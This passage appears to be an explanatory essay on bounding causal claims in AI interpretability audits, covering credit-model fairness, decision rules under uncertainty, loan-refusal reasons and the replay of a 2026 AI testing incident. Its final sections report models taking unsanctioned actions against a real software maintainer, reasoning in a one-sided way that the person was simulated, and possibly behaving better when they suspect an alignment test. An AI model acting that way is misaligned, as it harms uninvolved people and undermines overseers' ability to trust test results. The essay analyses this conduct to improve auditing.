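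The average of the three figures depends on how many versions of each explanation the search happens to find. It is currently 0.093, which looks like a breach. Three more explanations that put the reliance at 0.00 would lower it to 0.047, and the model would pass, even though nobody had learned anything new about how it treats foreigners. The range would still be 0.00 to 0.20.

Now suppose the bank agrees to run a few altered applications but will reveal only whether the model approves them. The auditor takes a foreign applicant from the records, changes the nationality to "citizen" and leaves the passport as it is. These are the predictions for two possible applicants:

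| Recorded score | If A is right | If B is right | If C is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.35, refused | 0.43, refused | 0.55, approved |
| 0.45 | 0.45, refused | 0.53, approved | 0.65, approved |

If the model refuses the first applicant, the auditor can rule out C. The range shrinks to 0.00–0.08, but it still includes the limit, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. If the model approves the second applicant, the auditor can rule out A. The range becomes 0.08–0.20, so the auditor can report a breach without knowing its exact size. If the model refuses the second applicant, the auditor can rule out B and C, leaving only A, which complies.

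The predicted scores are equally far apart for both applicants, but the second is the better choice because either answer from the bank, yes or no, separates the explanation that complies from the two that don't. When an audit has a limit to enforce, the most useful cases to test are those where compliant and non-compliant explanations predict different answers.

### Explanations that the search missed

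A search that found three explanations may have missed others, as it did in this example, where any split of the 0.20 between the two fields fits the records equally well. If showing a passport raised the score by 0.10, nationality would have to lower it by 0.30, and the reliance on nationality would be 0.30. The range of 0.00 to 0.20 therefore depends on the assumption that neither field raises a foreigner's score.

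Finding another explanation that fits can widen the range of compatible values but never narrow it. An auditor who has found one such explanation on each side of the limit can therefore safely conclude "we can't tell". A verdict of compliance or breach must hold for every explanation that fits, including those nobody has found, so the auditor needs a bound that covers them all. Molinari calls a set that contains every compatible value, and possibly some others, an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to work out than the exact identified set, and they can be enough to answer practical questions such as whether a policy does any harm.

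The test on the second applicant provides such a bound. The recorded score was 0.45, so if the model approves the altered application, the score has risen by at least 0.05 and the reliance for this applicant breaks the limit under any explanation. If the model refuses, the score has risen by less than 0.05 and the reliance is within the limit. To apply the result to other applicants, the auditor must assume that nationality affects them in the same way, which can be checked by altering more applications.

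Large networks rarely allow such a simple bound. An auditor can at least report which kinds of explanation the search covered, how many times it ran, and whether it looked for explanations unlike those already found. The search that produced 20 circuits for one GPT-2 task did look for such explanations. Running the auditor's search on a small model built to contain several known mechanisms would show how many it tends to miss. The auditor should run the search, because an audited company may pick the most flattering explanation that fits.

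### How often do researchers state their assumptions?

Auditors who rely on published research usually have to work out its assumptions themselves. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Three had some sensitivity analysis, but none of the ten included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false.

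Lin and Liu examined ten papers, mainly looking for those that use a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim also needs. They found this problem in five papers and a milder form in three more. The two papers that separated the score from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

These papers were chosen by hand and coded by one person, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Two people coded a second sample of 30 papers, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details. They recorded no section on identifying assumptions in any of the 30. This is very weak evidence about the full papers, because an abstract would rarely mention such a section.

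The coders agreed least about how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when chance alone would produce about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore

(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used scores in place of assumptions, and 19 or 26 papers did so, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. But vague coding rules or judging from abstracts alone would produce the same disagreement. Independent coders with the full texts could help separate these possibilities.

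The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper with a causal claim should:

- say in the abstract that the claim is causal and not just an association;
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- number its assumptions in a separate section, with reasons and evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
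- discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The list for the original GPT-2 circuit for the name task would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the score captures the behaviour. An auditor who read the second assumption would know to look for backup heads.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. A bigger gap is that their norm does not require a search for rival explanations, so a paper could follow all five points and still present only one of many circuits that fit equally well.

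### When the decision cannot wait

A range does not determine what to do, and Molinari treats decisions as a separate subject. Suppose two explanations of a model fit equally well. The model is safe to release if one is right and unsafe if the other is. Someone has to decide today, and the costs are these:

| Choice | Cost if safe | Cost if unsafe | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 100 | 100 |
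| Hold back | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret of a choice is its loss minus the loss of the best choice in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means picking the choice with the smallest maximum regret, which here is holding the model back.

The alternative is to minimise expected cost. If p is the probability that the unsafe explanation is right, approving costs 100p on average and holding back costs 10(1 − p). Approval is cheaper if

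100p < 10(1 − p), so p < 1/11

When explanations fit equally well, the fit leaves people's initial probabilities unchanged, so it does not determine p. Giving every explanation the same weight does not solve this, for the same reason that averaging the credit figures did not. With one safe and one unsafe explanation, p would be 1/2, and the auditor would hold back under the rule. If the search then found 18 more variants of the safe explanation, p would fall to 1/20, and the auditor would approve.

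Minimax regret doesn't require a probability, but it treats a far-fetched explanation the same as a plausible one. Even if everyone agreed that the unsafe explanation had a probability of one in a thousand, an auditor following the rule would still hold back, with an average loss of about 10 instead of 0.1. An auditor who uses it therefore needs some standard for which explanations are credible enough to include.

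Adding an option that nobody would take can also reverse the rule's choice. Suppose the company could also release the model immediately to everyone with no restrictions, which would gain 95 if the model is safe and lose 300 if it is not. The best outcome for a safe model is now a gain of 95, so the regret of holding back a safe model rises from 10 to 105. The largest regret is still 100 for approval, and it is 300 for the unrestricted release. The rule now selects approval, although the outcomes of approving and holding back have not changed. Many decision theorists regard this as a serious defect.

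Releasing the model to only some users is sometimes a useful middle option. If both losses are proportional to the number of users affected, releasing it to one user in 11 limits the regret to about 9.1 whether or not the model is safe. That is slightly better than holding it back entirely, and the company may learn something from the release. A partial release doesn't help if a single user could cause the full damage.

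The auditor doesn't need to choose between the rules. A report can state the threshold and let whoever makes the decision estimate the probability. Approval has the lower expected loss only if the decision-maker thinks the unsafe explanation has less than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. People who disagree about that chance can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If one says 20% and another says 60%, both should withhold approval, because both estimates are above the threshold.

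### Giving reasons for refusing a loan

A US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for its decision, so it can't send a range. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal consumer finance agency (CFPB), addressed how this duty applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a page from the consumer law centre NCLC, the CFPB did not question the conclusions of any of them in its withdrawal notice.

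The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular did not end it. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of which concerns notices of reasons.

One of these changes affects how much an audit's conclusion matters. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. In the bank example, explanation A describes a rule about documents that happens to affect foreigners, while C describes direct reliance on nationality. For an attribute that the Act protects, a lender could now be liable if an audit found something like C but not if it found something like A, even though the applicant's score is the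 same in both cases.

For a notice of reasons, the estimand is less obvious than it looks. The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two ways to pick the reasons for a low credit score, along with any method that gives similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the figures are:

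| Factor | This applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 38 | 50 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant falls 15 points short on credit history and 8 on credit use, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with everyone, the applicant falls 16 points short on credit history and 20 on credit use, so credit use is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons. A lender that names both factors avoids the problem in this case. If it names only one, it should at least record which comparison it used.

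Complex models add another difficulty because the lender has to reconstruct the reasons. Rudin and colleagues warn that such explanations may list the wrong factors, or list the right ones in too little detail to be useful, and that applicants cannot tell which has happened. They recommend interpretable models by default for high-stakes decisions like these, and argue that such models have none of these problems. That is mostly right for a points-based scorecard, since the points are the actual calculation. But the table also describes a scorecard, and its "principal reason" still depends on the comparison group.

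A lender that keeps a complex model can run it, which the auditor in the earlier example could not do at first. The lender can change each factor in a refused application, alone and in combination, to see which changes would reverse the decision. If either of two problems was enough for a refusal, as in the earlier housing example, the notice should name both. The lender should keep the range of explanations that still fit on file, where a regulator can ask for it.

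### Replaying an incident

Investigators can rerun an AI incident with one thing changed. In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project and described this person as a simulated part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

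In August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Two explanations accounted for what the model said and did in the original transcript. The model might have made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known more. Or its reasoning might have favoured whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, call motivated reasoning. The researchers gave the model better information because the two explanations differ about what it would then do.

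Models on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before a key action and replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, without internet access. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

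With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued in all 25 runs even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence that the model did not simply misunderstand the facts. They are also evidence against it being willing to do anything to finish its task, because the explicit instruction stopped it in 22 runs. The model could work out from the facts that it should stop, but it reliably acted on that conclusion only when the summary stated it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this without details of the training.

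How many models show a gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

The researchers also studied the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file fits a real person just as well. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them most often in Mythos 5's answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.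 Other Anthropic models were less capable but made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain Mythos 5's errors.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was simulated had a false conclusion and were more likely to be bad. A general tendency to see simulations everywhere would also produce errors in this direction. To tell motivated reasoning from this general tendency, researchers could design a task that the model is allowed to continue only if its target is real. If the reasoning is motivated, the errors should then favour "real". If the model has a general tendency to see simulations, they should still favour "simulated".

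### Are the newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 took the final unsanctioned step in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The later models may be better aligned, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, and models that suspect this generally behave better. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

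Manski's bounds give the range of values a quantity could take, whatever the missing data would have shown. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model would take the final step if it never suspected an alignment test. In runs where it did suspect one, the missing data is what it would have done otherwise. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, so its rate lies between about 58% and 62%. If a newer model never took the final step but voiced suspicion in 70% of runs (an invented figure), its rate could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

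These ranges assume that a model writes down its suspicions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of cases. If it had silently suspected this in 45% of runs, its range would widen to 15–100%. The true share of runs with silent suspicion is probably lower, because the question may have prompted the idea, but nobody can determine it from the transcripts.

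A model may also think that its surroundings are fake without wondering what the test is for. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this simulation awareness and argues that it threatens the results less, because a model that doesn't know what the testers are measuring can't adjust its behaviour to suit them. Simulation awareness can still distort the results in the other direction if the model acts more recklessly because it thinks nobody real is involved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the final step in 32% of runs but said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. By the same bounds, the rate at which it would take that step without that belief could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

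Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and it kept acting on that claim after the researchers supplied evidence against it. An auditor who dismissed every run in which a model said it was in a simulation would have dismissed the original incident too.
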